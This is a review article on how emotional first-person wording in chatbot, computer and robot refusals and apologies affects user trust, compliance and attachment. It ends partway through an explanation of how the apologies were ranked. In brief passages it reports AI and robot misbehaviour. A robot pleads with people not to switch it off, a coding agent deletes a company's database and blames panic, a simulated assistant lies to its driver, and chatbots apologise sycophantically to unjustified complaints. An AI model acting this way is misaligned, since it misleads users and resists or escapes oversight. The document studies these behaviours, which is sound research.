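# Emotional First-Person Language in AI Refusals and Apologies: Effects on Users

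## What emotional first-person wording is and how its effects are measured

Emotional first-person wording is language in which an AI system speaks as "I" and expresses regret, sympathy or another feeling. Chatbots use it mostly when they turn down a request or correct a mistake, with phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I realise this cost you time" or "I feel terrible about this". Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, and people's writing contains many apologies. Researchers in psychology, linguistics and human–computer interaction have studied whether emotional wording changes how people treat the system. They look mainly at how much people trust it, whether they accept its refusals and follow its advice, and how attached they become to it.

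### Ten example lines

In one situation, a user asks a chatbot for an old colleague's home address, and the chatbot declines. In another, a user points out that the chatbot gave the wrong closing time for a museum, and the chatbot corrects it.

| Wording | Refusal | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | "Looking up private addresses isn't possible here." | "The earlier answer was wrong. The museum closes at five." |
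| Neutral first person | "I can't look up private addresses." | "I gave you the wrong time. The museum closes at five." |
| Regret formula | "I'm sorry, I can't look up private addresses." | "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong time. The museum closes at five." |
| Empathic statement | "I realise you were hoping to get back in touch, but I can't look up private addresses." | "I realise this may have cost you a trip. I gave you the wrong time. The museum closes at five." |
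| Self-feeling claim | "I feel terrible about this, but I can't look up private addresses." | "I feel terrible about this. I gave you the wrong time. The museum closes at five." |

Emotional first-person wording includes regret formulas, empathic statements and self-feeling claims. A regret formula is a short conventional phrase such as "I'm sorry", an empathic statement is about the user's feelings or loss, and a self-feeling claim, such as "I feel terrible", attributes an emotion to the system. The line between regret formulas and self-feeling claims is a little blurry, since "sorry" also literally reports how the speaker feels. *AI Apology*, a research review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), separates them in its list of twelve components of an apology. It treats the word "sorry" only as a cue that an apology is under way, and lists "I feel truly awful about what happened" separately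 as an expression of regret.

Real replies mix these freely. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report opening a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost the user $130. Copilot had no way of checking the error, but it replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", that it understood how frustrating this was, and that "Your trust is important to me". It then asked what the topic had been.

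This mixing makes it hard to tell what effect the emotion has. The neutral lines differ from the impersonal ones mainly by adding the pronoun "I". The emotional lines add emotion, but they are also longer. None of the ten lines gives a reason or suggests an alternative, such as writing to the colleague through her old employer.

Giving a reason for a refusal can make people more satisfied with it, even without emotional wording. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with AI answers, some true, some false and, for most participants, a few refusals. Some people saw only a flat statement that the AI was unable to answer. Others also saw a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted. None of the refusals expressed sympathy or regret. When two of the 18 replies were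 refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance. If people in an experiment prefer a sympathetic refusal that includes a reason to a curt one that doesn't, the reason alone may therefore account for their preference.

Length is harder to control because adding sympathy adds words. An experimenter can pad the neutral version with a sentence of similar length, but that sentence also adds some content.

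### Why a refusal needs softening

Linguists use the idea of face, the self-image a person wants others to respect, to explain why people soften refusals. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea, and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to have one's self-image valued, and negative face, the wish to act without being imposed on. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a refusal threatens both. The user who wants the address learns that the request was unwelcome and that the plan has to change.

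People soften a refusal by apologising, hedging or giving a reason, each of which gives up some of the speaker's face to protect the hearer's. They also suggest alternatives, though a suggestion is itself a small imposition. The reason they choose assigns blame. "I'm not able to" puts it on the speaker, "my guidelines don't allow it" on an outside authority, and "that would invade her privacy" on the person who asked. A refusal can therefore open with "I'm sorry" and still leave the user feeling told off. For similar reasons, Li and colleagues code apology, empathy, reasons and alternatives as separate features of a refusal, and they distinguish alternatives that a model only offers from those it delivers.

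It isn't obvious how much of this applies to machines. A person who apologises for saying no visibly gives up a little standing, but a chatbot has no standing to lose. Users who think about this might reasonably discount the apology, though they may not think about it in the middle of a conversation.

### What an apology contains

In his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*, the philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a "categorical apology", his term for the weightiest kind. The person apologising gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, and really is the one responsible. They name the actual harm instead of a smaller one, name the moral principle that makes it wrong, and share that principle with the victim. They treat the victim as a moral agent, regret the act without conditions, and tell the victim so directly. They commit to reform and redress, they mean it, and they feel fitting emotions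 such as guilt and sorrow. Smith intends the list as a benchmark, and many good apologies lack some of these features.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, use Smith's list to sort chatbot apologies into three types:

- A rote apology only says sorry, like the recorded message on a phone line that apologises for the wait.
- An explanatory apology adds the cause of the error. It draws on the features about facts, responsibility and harm.
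- An empathic apology adds the effect on the user, and draws on the features about regret, sincerity, emotion and respect for the victim.

In one of their scenarios, a chatbot invents a research citation. In the rote version, the chatbot says "I'm sorry" and supplies a real paper. In the explanatory version, it adds that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, and in the empathic version, it adds that false citations waste time and cause frustration. All three versions end with the same real paper, which is good design. But the empathic version also opens with "I am so sorry" instead of "I'm sorry", so the strength of the regret changes along with the content.

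The regret-formula correction in the table above is a rote apology. Adding "I read the summer timetable" would make it explanatory, and adding the line about the wasted trip would make it empathic.

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can only apologise by rote, however elaborate the words. They say a chatbot produces "I" because its training text is full of "I", and that it feels no remorse. It can't commit to doing better, and in many products it keeps no memory of the conversation once the user closes it. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint is unjustified. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026), a paper on support for caregivers, describes a similar problem when a chatbot talks about its own past, because the words take the form of a personal disclosure but refer to no experience. This objection applies most strongly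 to self-feeling claims, because they assert nothing except the feeling.

Magnus and colleagues reject the suggestion that users can play along with a chatbot's apologies as they do with its statements. People already treat those statements as if they were testimony, and learn from them, without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything. Magnus and colleagues argue that this works because statements are about the world, whereas pretending that an apology is sincere only tells the user about an imaginary chatbot. They allow that apologies would carry information if a chatbot apologised more for worse errors and declined to apologise when it had made none. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the chatbot feeling anything. Harland and colleagues count informing the other person as one of three functions of an apology, along with soothing them and restoring the norm that the offender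 broke.

### Two predictions

There are two obvious guesses about how people will react to all this, and they conflict.

The first comes from CASA, short for "computers are social actors", the finding that people apply social rules to machines they know to be machines. Clifford Nass and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s. On this view, people can respond socially to a chatbot's "I'm sorry" without believing it has a mind, because they normally respond that way to apologies. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a founding experiment with 132 people and did not find the original effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* nevertheless expects CASA to hold for chatbots, because they are newer and give stronger social cues. That is plausible, but if the effect depends on novelty, it may wear off for chatbots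 too.

The rival prediction is that emotion from a machine sounds false, and some users report this. One participant in *When AI feels more human* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users, said of phrases like "I understand you", "I can still feel the coldness of those words". In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one person distrusted the chatbot because software cannot feel, while another found its message "kind" despite knowing it was automated.

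Bingjie Liu and S. Shyam Sundar tested the two predictions against each other in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018). In one experiment, 158 people read a conversation with a chatbot that gave advice on a sensitive health matter, and in another, 88 people talked to one. Some versions of the chatbot only gave advice, while others added a line such as "I am sorry to hear that" or "I understand your anxiety about the situation". People favoured the versions with sympathy or empathy, as CASA predicts.

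*Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, a Penn State news article on the study, reports that, surprisingly, people who doubted that machines can feel responded well to the sympathetic phrases, while people who thought machine emotion was possible reacted badly. Liu suggests that the doubters took the phrases as courtesies. If so, a regret formula may be safe because nobody takes it literally, and a self-feeling claim may be riskier because it is harder to hear as mere politeness. The study didn't test this difference between the two kinds of wording, and 88 people is a small group to divide by belief.

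### Trust, compliance and attachment

Trust is willingness to rely on the system. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate, for example, how "trustworthy" or "reliable" the system seems on a scale of one to five. Ratings are easy to collect, but ratings of different qualities can be hard to separate. Nahar and colleagues collected thirteen ratings, including friendly, competent, trustworthy and useful, and the answers were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score. On a questionnaire like that, a rise in "trust" could just be a rise in liking. Behaviour, such as whether people drop their own answer for the AI's, is better evidence of trust.

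User compliance means that the user accepts a refusal, follows advice or does what the system asks. Researchers can count how many people follow a recommendation, or how many drop a refused request instead of rewording it and trying again. Compliance overlaps with trust when the system gives advice, but a person who doesn't trust the system may still accept a refusal only because they see no way around it.

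Attachment is an emotional bond with the system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaires, time spent, and separation distress, which is sadness when a conversation ends or the system becomes unavailable. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire with four dimensions. One of them, "emotional realism", covers the user's sense that the AI genuinely cares and understands, and their willingness to attribute consciousness to it. Time spent is the weakest measure on its own, because people also spend hours with tools that are merely useful.

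Many experiments instead measure which reply people prefer, which is easy to mistake for trust. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, had 40 people assemble bags of sweets with supplies from a delivery robot, which failed on purpose by stopping too far away. In one round, the robot gave a fixed apology for the delay. In another, an AI model described the person's apparent mood from video and rewrote the apology to suit it. Although 31 people preferred the tailored apology, it produced no more trust in the robot than the fixed one, and trust with either apology was lower than in a round without a failure. One participant said the robot "wasn't totally trustworthy because it failed twice". A sample of 40 could miss a small difference in trust, but the results for preference and trust still differed clearly.

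Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found a similar split with chatbots. They prompted a Gemini model to show different amounts of affective empathy, which is sharing the user's feelings, and cognitive empathy, which is working out what those feelings are. More affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but didn't change trust. More cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In a separate group, the researchers varied the chatbot's competence, and trust was about 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent. Most of the 115 participants were around twenty years old, so the effect sizes may differ for other people.

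Even two measures of liking can give different results. In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people could choose whether a human or an AI would respond to a painful situation. They tended to choose the human, but rated the AI's responses higher when they did choose it, so ratings alone would not have shown their reluctance to choose the AI.

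Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so more trust is not always better. If a chatbot gets museum hours right six times in ten, a user who checks its answers is better off than one who has stopped checking because it apologised politely for an earlier mistake. According to Harland and colleagues, people with too little trust turn away from a system that could help them, and people with too much rely on it where they shouldn't. Finding higher trust after an apology therefore doesn't establish a benefit. Whether users benefit depends on how often the system is right, which many experiments don't vary.

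### How a model learns to apologise

A language model first learns to apologise from human text, and preference training can then make its apologies more frequent. In this training, people compare pairs of replies and say which is better, a second model (the reward model) usually learns to imitate their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score higher. If raters pick the reply with "I'm sorry" slightly more often, even for no good reason, the chatbot can learn to say it in general, including to users whose complaints are wrong. Developers can also make apologies less frequent by rewarding plainer replies, and the leading models have changed how often they apologise.

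This kind of training rewards the replies people prefer, which are not always the ones they trust more. Training on the choices of Hong and colleagues' participants would favour the tailored apology, even though it earned no extra trust. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A chatbot trained on their satisfaction scores would therefore learn to guess rather than refuse.

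## Computers and robots that apologised before chatbots

Programmers wrote apologies into software long before language models began producing them. From the 1990s to the early 2020s, researchers tested these apologies in computer games, online lessons, warehouse robots and driving assistants. They usually fixed the wording in advance, so they knew what each group had read or heard. This makes their results easier to interpret than those of many chatbot studies, but their machines less like chatbots.

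### Politeness towards a desktop computer

In the founding CASA experiment, in the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had Stanford students take a short lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching but never apologised. People tend to give a kinder answer to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party who asks about it. To see whether this also applied to computers, the researchers had one group rate the teaching on the same computer and another group rate it on an identical computer in a different room. Heyselaar, who repeated the experiment about three decades later, gives the original averages as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with about ten students in each group. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which Nass's team took as a sign of white lies.

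The students were polite to the program even though it called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no words that suggested feelings. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to anything that does. If so, a computer that said "I'm sorry" would presumably get at least as much courtesy. But people can be polite to a computer without trusting it, and a student who inflates a rating out of politeness may still think the lesson was poor.

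### Apologies in games and error messages

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested a program designed to calm people down after a computer had annoyed them. The researchers told 70 people, most of them MIT students, that they were trying out a new web game and could win $100. The players had five minutes to collect treasure in a maze. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. Klein (1999), in *Computer Response to User Frustration*, the master's thesis behind the paper, lists nine freezes that added up to 81 seconds and came more often towards the end, when players could often see treasure they couldn't reach.

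Everyone then answered questions on the screen. Some people were asked nothing about their feelings and had no chance to mention the freezes. Others could report the problem and say how they felt. The rest could do this too, and the program replied. It described the player's frustration ("Wow! It sounds like you felt terribly frustrated playing this game"), asked whether that was right, said that it "must feel lousy", and apologised for "its part in giving you a crummy experience". If the player said the description was wrong, the program apologised for that too, starting with "Sorry about that" and working up to "this computer's sincere apologies".

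Players then played a second round with no freezes and no prize. Klein had deliberately made the game dull. Players had to stay for three minutes and could continue for up to twenty. Among those who had experienced the freezes, people who had used the responsive program continued past the required three minutes for an average of 79% longer than the others.

Playing time is harder to fake than a rating. Klein also designed the three questionnaires to take the same time and gave them the same chatty tone, which partly controls for the greater length of sympathetic replies. But the program listened, checked its guess, sympathised and apologised, and any of these could have produced the effect. Klein and colleagues ask whether the effect needs both empathy and sympathy.

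It is also unclear whether the program relieved frustration, as Klein and his colleagues conclude. People who had experienced no freezes also played longer after using it, and the benefit was not significantly larger for the frustrated players. A program that works by relieving frustration should help frustrated people most, though with only eleven or twelve people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference. Players' satisfaction ratings after the second game didn't differ between the questionnaires, and those who used the responsive program scored no more points per minute, although Klein had expected calmer people to play better. Klein's thesis discusses the line between helping people manage their emotions and manipulating them, which is a reasonable concern because the program's main effect was that people spent longer on a boring game.

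Tzeng (2004), in *Toward a more civilized design*, isolated the apology more cleanly. Tzeng had 269 high-school students play a computer guessing game in eight groups, which differed in the game's difficulty, whether the feedback was apologetic, and whether it came with emotional icons. The apologies gave students a more pleasant experience, and the icons made the program look better, but the program's actual performance still mattered most when students assessed it. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' much later finding that a chatbot's competence affected trust far more than its empathy did.

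Akgün (2007), in *The Effect of Apologetic Error Messages and Mood States*, instead looked at how well people thought they had done. Akgün cites a 1985 experiment by Resnik and Lammers in which people performed considerably better after human-like error messages than after machine-like ones.

Akgün's study had three phases and 310 Turkish university students. In the first phase, students wrote what they thought a computer should say after an online lesson had gone wrong. Akgün sorted their answers into the standard parts of an apology, such as accepting responsibility, explaining, offering a repair and promising that it won't happen again. The mix resembled the one people use with each other. Akgün then built two apologies from common combinations, wrote a plain error message for comparison, and confirmed in the second phase that readers saw only the first two as apologies. Many later studies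 skip this check. In the third phase, students filled in a questionnaire about their mood, took a lesson and a test with a deliberate fault in it, and saw one of the three messages. The effect of the apologies on how students judged their own performance depended on both the student's mood and what the apology contained.

### Feelings about itself and feelings about the user

In all of these programs, the emotional wording was mostly about the user or was a conventional "sorry". Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005), in *Computers that care*, came closest to comparing a computer's claim about its own feelings with an empathic statement. They had 96 people play blackjack alongside an on-screen character with a human face. Depending on the group, the character reacted emotionally to its own wins and losses, to the player's, to both, or to neither. The researchers call the first kind of reaction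 self-oriented emotion and the second empathic emotion. They balanced the pairings of male and female players with male and female characters.

People who saw the character express empathic emotion liked it more, rated it as more trustworthy, and felt that it cared about and supported them. Self-oriented emotion did not have these effects.

The experiment only partly supports having a chatbot talk about the user's feelings and leave out its own. Brave and colleagues divided emotions by whether they were about the character's own luck or the player's, and the empathic character still showed emotions of its own, such as sadness that the player had lost. A chatbot that writes "I feel terrible that this cost you a trip" claims a feeling of its own, but the feeling is about the user's loss, so in this experiment it would count as empathic. "I realise this cost you a trip" acknowledges the same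 loss without claiming a feeling. Developers who write apologies have to choose between these two sentences, but Brave and colleagues didn't compare them. Their result does count against having a chatbot focus on its own troubles, as when it explains a mistake by saying that it panicked.

A finding of no effect among 96 people doesn't show that self-oriented emotion is harmless, or that it never helps. The character also hadn't done anything wrong, so its sympathy didn't have to make up for an error. Trust was measured by a rating, and the players had no reason to rely on the character. People who rate a sympathetic character as trustworthy might still check its work.

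Robot researchers took up the work on empathy, often using *iCat*, a desktop robot with a cat's face. According to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathy in robots, users preferred robots that showed empathy through their expressions and movements, and empathic behaviour could make interactions longer and more engaging.

### Robots that apologise for their mistakes

When a robot drops a parcel or takes a wrong turn, its user has good reason to trust it less. Researchers call whatever the robot then does to win back trust "trust repair". *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the usual methods and describes the results as mixed. It suggests that the results may depend on timing, the kind and severity of the mistake, how often the robot has failed, and how human it seems.

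The confusion arises partly because trust has several parts. Harland and colleagues distinguish between belief in someone's ability, integrity and goodwill. An apology can plausibly show goodwill, but it is harder to see how it could show ability when, for example, a robot has a faulty camera. They mention an early study by Engelhardt and Hansson (2017) in which apologies restored how much people liked a robot but had less effect on how intelligent it seemed. If an experimenter averages ratings of all these qualities, the result will depend partly on which questions were asked.

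Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, avoided this problem by measuring what people did. Participants in a simulated office first followed a robot that guided them badly. Then an emergency began, and they had to decide whether to follow the same robot to an exit. The robot apologised for its mistake, promised to do better, or gave an extra reason to trust it. Each of these messages could persuade people to follow the robot again if it came when the robot asked them to follow, but not if it came straight after the mistake.

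A statement that people have half forgotten by the time they must choose is less persuasive than one they have just heard. A chatbot usually apologises and gives its new answer in the same message, so the user reads the apology just before deciding whether to trust the answer. This could make its apologies more persuasive than most robot apologies. Whether that is good for the user depends on the new answer. In the evacuation, it depended on whether the robot now knew the way, and a robot that had just got lost might not.

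The clearest early evidence that expressing regret itself helps restore trust comes from *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021). Participants carried out a mission resembling a first-person shooter game with an artificial teammate that was supposed to warn them of danger. After failing to detect an approaching enemy, the teammate expressed regret, explained the failure, did both, or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message included regret, and it recovered more when the message also included an explanation.

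This result favours emotional wording, which is hard to reconcile with the results in which performance mattered most. The setting may explain the difference. A teammate that lets an enemy walk up to you seems to have failed in something like loyalty, and regret may be a fitting response, whereas a guessing game puts nobody in danger. The experiment used only one kind of failure and one mission, so it can't settle the question. Later experiments with language models have repeated the comparison between rote and explanatory apologies for factual errors.

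#### Who takes the blame

The effect of an apology can also depend on where the agent places the blame. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, compared apologies in which an agent blamed itself with apologies in which it blamed something else, and varied whether the agent seemed human-like or machine-like. The human-like agent regained more trust by blaming itself, while the machine-like agent regained more by blaming an outside cause. Perhaps people expect a human-like agent to take responsibility, but see the same admission from a machine only as confirmation that it is defective.

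Other experiments favour taking the blame more generally. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), in its survey of robot research, reports that apologies that accept responsibility can do better than denials and were a robust choice across different kinds of failure. It also reports that a denial sometimes does worse than saying nothing, which makes sense if the user saw the robot fail. A chatbot has more room to deny a mistake, because the user often can't tell whether its answer was wrong.

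#### Apologies after repeated mistakes

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert have studied robots that fail more than once. Their 2023 online experiment with 400 Americans helps explain why some people accept a robot's apology and others don't.

The participants worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that fetched ten boxes, and they checked each box's serial number against a screen. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries. After each mistake it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better, or stayed silent, depending on the group. A fifth group worked with a robot that made no mistakes. Before the task, all participants rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings, such as fear or joy, and how far it could have intentions.

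Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot was more capable of feeling. The same was true of denials but not of promises. People's beliefs about the robot's intentions made no detectable difference to how well any of the three worked. Esterwood and Robert suggest that a robot that seems able to feel also seems sincere.

This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Sundar's finding that people who doubted that machines can feel responded well to sympathy from a chatbot, while people who thought machines could feel responded badly. The findings may be compatible, because a sceptic can take sympathy for a health worry as a courtesy but might find an apology for the wrong box empty when it comes from something that can't regret anything. Something else could also explain one of the results. Esterwood and Robert measured people's beliefs and didn't try to change them, so people who see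 feelings in robots may differ from the others in further ways. Denials followed the same pattern even though they express no regret, which hints at such a difference. The warehouse study is larger, but neither study is strong enough for a developer to predict which users will welcome an apology.

In Esterwood and Robert's study, apologies kept working across all three mistakes for people who saw the robot as capable of feeling, but studies more often find that repeated apologies become less effective. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore belief in a robot's ability and integrity as mistakes pile up. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that apologised with facial expressions and sounds after failing at a delivery task and an information task. The apology repaired more of the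 lost trust after the delivery failure than after the information failure, and overall it only partly restored people's belief that the robot was reliable. After one failure, 90% of people were willing to try again; after two, 63% were. The weaker effect after the information failure is a little discouraging because that is the task that resembles what chatbots do.

*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) reports that a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost significantly more trust than one that had made a general apology. This is directly relevant to chatbots, which readily say "I'll be more careful next time" but usually can't ensure that they will be, as the user may find out within a few minutes.

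#### An apology for a lie

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, is the one robot experiment here with an openly emotional apology. The participants drove a simulated car to take a dying friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival they learned that there had been no police, and they asked the assistant why it had given them false information. It gave one of five answers:

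- a basic apology, which said sorry for deceiving them
- an emotional apology, which said it was "very sorry from the bottom of my heart" and asked for forgiveness
- an explanatory apology, which said it had lied because it feared they would drive recklessly
- a bare "I am sorry", which didn't admit to a lie
- no apology, only a statement that they had arrived

None of the answers fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" came closest. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one that explained it worked better than the emotional one.

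The researchers think participants who received the bare apology trusted the assistant more because people assume a machine's false statement is a malfunction, and an apology without a confession doesn't correct that assumption. These participants knew less about what the assistant had done, so their higher trust was badly calibrated. A company that chose its apology wording by trust ratings alone would still choose the bare apology.

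The emotional wording had no benefit that the explanation didn't provide more effectively. I wouldn't be surprised if a line as florid as "from the bottom of my heart" did worse than a plainer expression of feeling, so the results may apply more to overdone apologies than to emotional ones in general.

### Robots that protest

Some robots have also used emotional language to stop people from doing something, which is closer to a refusal than to an apology. Researchers have directly measured whether people complied with these robots.

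In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) had people order a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. The robot obeyed some participants, but with others it objected to destroying its own tower, then pleaded and showed growing distress if they insisted. Participants who heard the protests were significantly more likely to leave the tower standing and felt less comfortable giving the order. Briggs and Scheutz were interested in robots that might talk an operator out of an unethical command, but they also discuss the ethical risk of using displays of emotion to influence people.

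In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) let 85 people choose whether to switch off a robot they had worked with. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on, saying "I am scared that it will not brighten up again", and 13 of the 43 did. Some said they felt sorry for it, and others said they didn't want to act against its will.

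The researchers also varied whether the robot had earlier chatted in a friendly, personal way or stuck to the task like a machine. People hesitated longest when the machine-like robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed of it. A claim about its own feelings may therefore get more attention when it comes from a system that has been businesslike until then than from a chatty one, although attention and hesitation do not necessarily mean agreement.

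Both experiments show that a machine's expressed feelings can change what people do, at least once and in a laboratory, but not that emotional wording makes people accept a refusal. In both cases the robot pleaded on its own behalf, and people could easily give in because they only had to leave a task unfinished. A user who asks a chatbot to write something wants the result, and a chatbot that says it feels awful about declining isn't asking the user to spare it anything. Companion apps that plead with users who try to leave are more like these robots.

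The two experiments also did not separate emotion from other influences, such as the request itself. Some people will go along with a clear request like "please don't" however it is worded. Neither experiment included a robot that objected calmly, for instance by saying that the tower should stay up. That comparison would have been the most useful one for deciding how a chatbot should word a refusal.

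### Apologies that begin to annoy

Most of these machines apologised once or a few times. *When Computers Should Say They Are Sorry* (Zorge, 2019), a graduation thesis at Leiden University, looked at what happens when a computer keeps apologising. There was some reason to expect people to respond well, since Zorge cites an experiment by Park and colleagues (2012) in which people preferred an apologetic system to a neutral or an aggressive one.

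Thirty people played ten rounds of a memory game with two computer teammates. In each round they saw six household objects in quick succession and had to put them back in order, and the team scored a point only if nobody made a mistake. After a mistake, the player said who was to blame. One teammate apologised no matter whom the player blamed, while the other apologised only if the player blamed it. The teammates were equally skilled and nearly always gave the same answers.

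At first people were more satisfied with the teammate that always apologised. Their satisfaction with it then fell steadily and dropped below neutral at around the seventh round, while their satisfaction with the selective teammate stayed about the same. A study with a single round would therefore have favoured constant apologies. The averages for the whole game don't show this change, because they were almost identical, at 0.29 and 0.25 on a scale from −4 to +4. At the end, 21 of the 30 people chose the selective teammate for another round.

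Many participants disliked the unjustified apologies. Some thought the teammate that always apologised had made more mistakes, even though they had seen its answers. A few were annoyed because its apologies contradicted their own view of who was at fault. But some people found the selective teammate too quiet, and one said they would "rather have the wrong feedback than no feedback at all".

Zorge's selective teammate apologised when the player blamed it, rightly or wrongly, so it always agreed with the player about who was at fault. The experiment therefore didn't quite test whether a machine should apologise only when it has actually made a mistake. Zorge acknowledges this and argues that only the user's view of the fault matters for a pleasant experience. That may be true of a memory game, but a chatbot following the same rule would apologise even to users whose complaints are wrong. Separating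 actual from perceived fault would require a third teammate that apologised for its real mistakes and politely disagreed when wrongly blamed.

Thirty people is a small group, and most of them were young. The mistakes also came one after another, which is harsher than ordinary life. The thesis is probably more relevant to heavy users, since someone who spends an afternoon fixing code with a chatbot could easily read ten apologies, while someone who gets one wrong answer a week may never tire of "I'm sorry".

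### Whether CASA still holds

Many researchers in this field designed their machines on the assumption that people respond socially to computers (CASA). If people no longer do, the older results may be out of date.

Heyselaar's replication is the most direct reason to think so. It followed the scripts of the 1994 experiment closely, including the questions about American teenagers and the computer's praise for itself. Its 132 participants, mostly young women in the Netherlands, rated the computer 5.7 on average, whether they answered on the same machine or on the one next door. Their answers were also no more uniform on the same machine, so the replication didn't find the supposed sign of white lies either.

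Heyselaar concludes that CASA applies only to technology that is still new to people. The students in the original research knew computers mainly as tools for writing and e-mail, and a computer that talked about its own teaching was new to them. Heyselaar also mentions a study in which people spent three weeks chatting with a chatbot as a possible friend and found it less likeable and believable with each conversation.

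Heyselaar also raises another explanation, that people today may assume all computers are connected, so a rating typed in the next room reaches the first machine anyway. In that case they would be polite in both rooms. The numbers are compatible with this, since the replication's 5.7 is close to the 5.6 that the original students gave when they were supposedly being polite, and well above the 4.5 they gave when they weren't. This is weak evidence, because it compares averages across thirty years and two countries. But because this explanation is possible, we can't tell from the replication whether people have stopped being polite to computers or have started being polite to all of them.

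Other attempts have also had weak or negative results. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), reported that people were polite to computers that interviewed them. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the same idea with a robot, but their data didn't support it. Even after *One size fits all?* adapted a psychological test of small kindnesses for use with robots, people treated the robots less considerately than they treat humans. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

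So the strong claim, that everyone automatically treats every computer like a person, looks wrong, but a weaker one could be right. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of CASA in which frequent users of these systems gradually learn separate social rules for machines. On this view, they still respond socially to a chatbot, but in ways they have learned from using chatbots.

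None of the replications tested an apology. Nass's program and Heyselaar's both avoided "I" and all emotional language, so the failure to find politeness towards them is weak evidence about a system that uses both constantly. A fluent chatbot can also name the specific mistake, describe the problem it caused the user and answer a follow-up question, so its apologies might work better than the fixed lines in these experiments. They might also lose their effect sooner, because the chatbot can produce a new one in every message and people have already seen so many.

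The robot results also carry over unevenly to chatbots. People usually see a robot make a mistake and can see whether its next attempt goes better. Chatbot users often learn of an error only by checking elsewhere, so an apology may be the first sign of one, and the corrected answer may be just as hard to judge as the original. The wording of the apology therefore influences trust more than it does when users can see the mistake themselves. The robots that protested also had bodies and voices, and text on a screen may move people less than a small robot that begs.

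## Rote, explanatory and empathic apologies for chatbot errors

A chatbot that has made a mistake can just say sorry, explain what went wrong, or acknowledge the trouble it caused. Ashktorab and colleagues call these rote, explanatory and empathic apologies. When they asked people to choose between them, people generally preferred an explanation, though not for every kind of mistake. But an explanation is only useful if it is true, and AI systems sometimes explain their mistakes with feelings, as in 2025, when a coding agent that had deleted a company's database said it had "panicked".

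### Choosing between apologies

Ashktorab and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 162 of them. The participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have told a boy the same. In another, the chatbot invents a research paper. In the last, it gives Alice the wrong time for a reservation.

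Alice points out the mistake, and the participant picks one of two apologies. These are the three apologies for the wrong time:

- The rote apology was "I'm sorry. Your booking is for 6:00 PM New York Time."
- The explanatory apology also began with "I'm sorry", but then added that "I didn't account for the time zone difference" before giving the correct time.
- The empathic apology began with "I'm so sorry", acknowledged that the mistake had perhaps confused and inconvenienced Alice, and then gave the correct time.

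Alice accepted whichever apology the participant chose and thanked the chatbot. Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every mistake, making nine choices in total. The researchers used a tenth conversation, in which the chatbot stuck to its mistake, to check that participants were paying attention.

### Turning choices into a ranking

The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley–Terry model, which also works for ranking sports teams from match results. The model gives each apology a positive score. The chance that someone chooses apology A over apology B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores:

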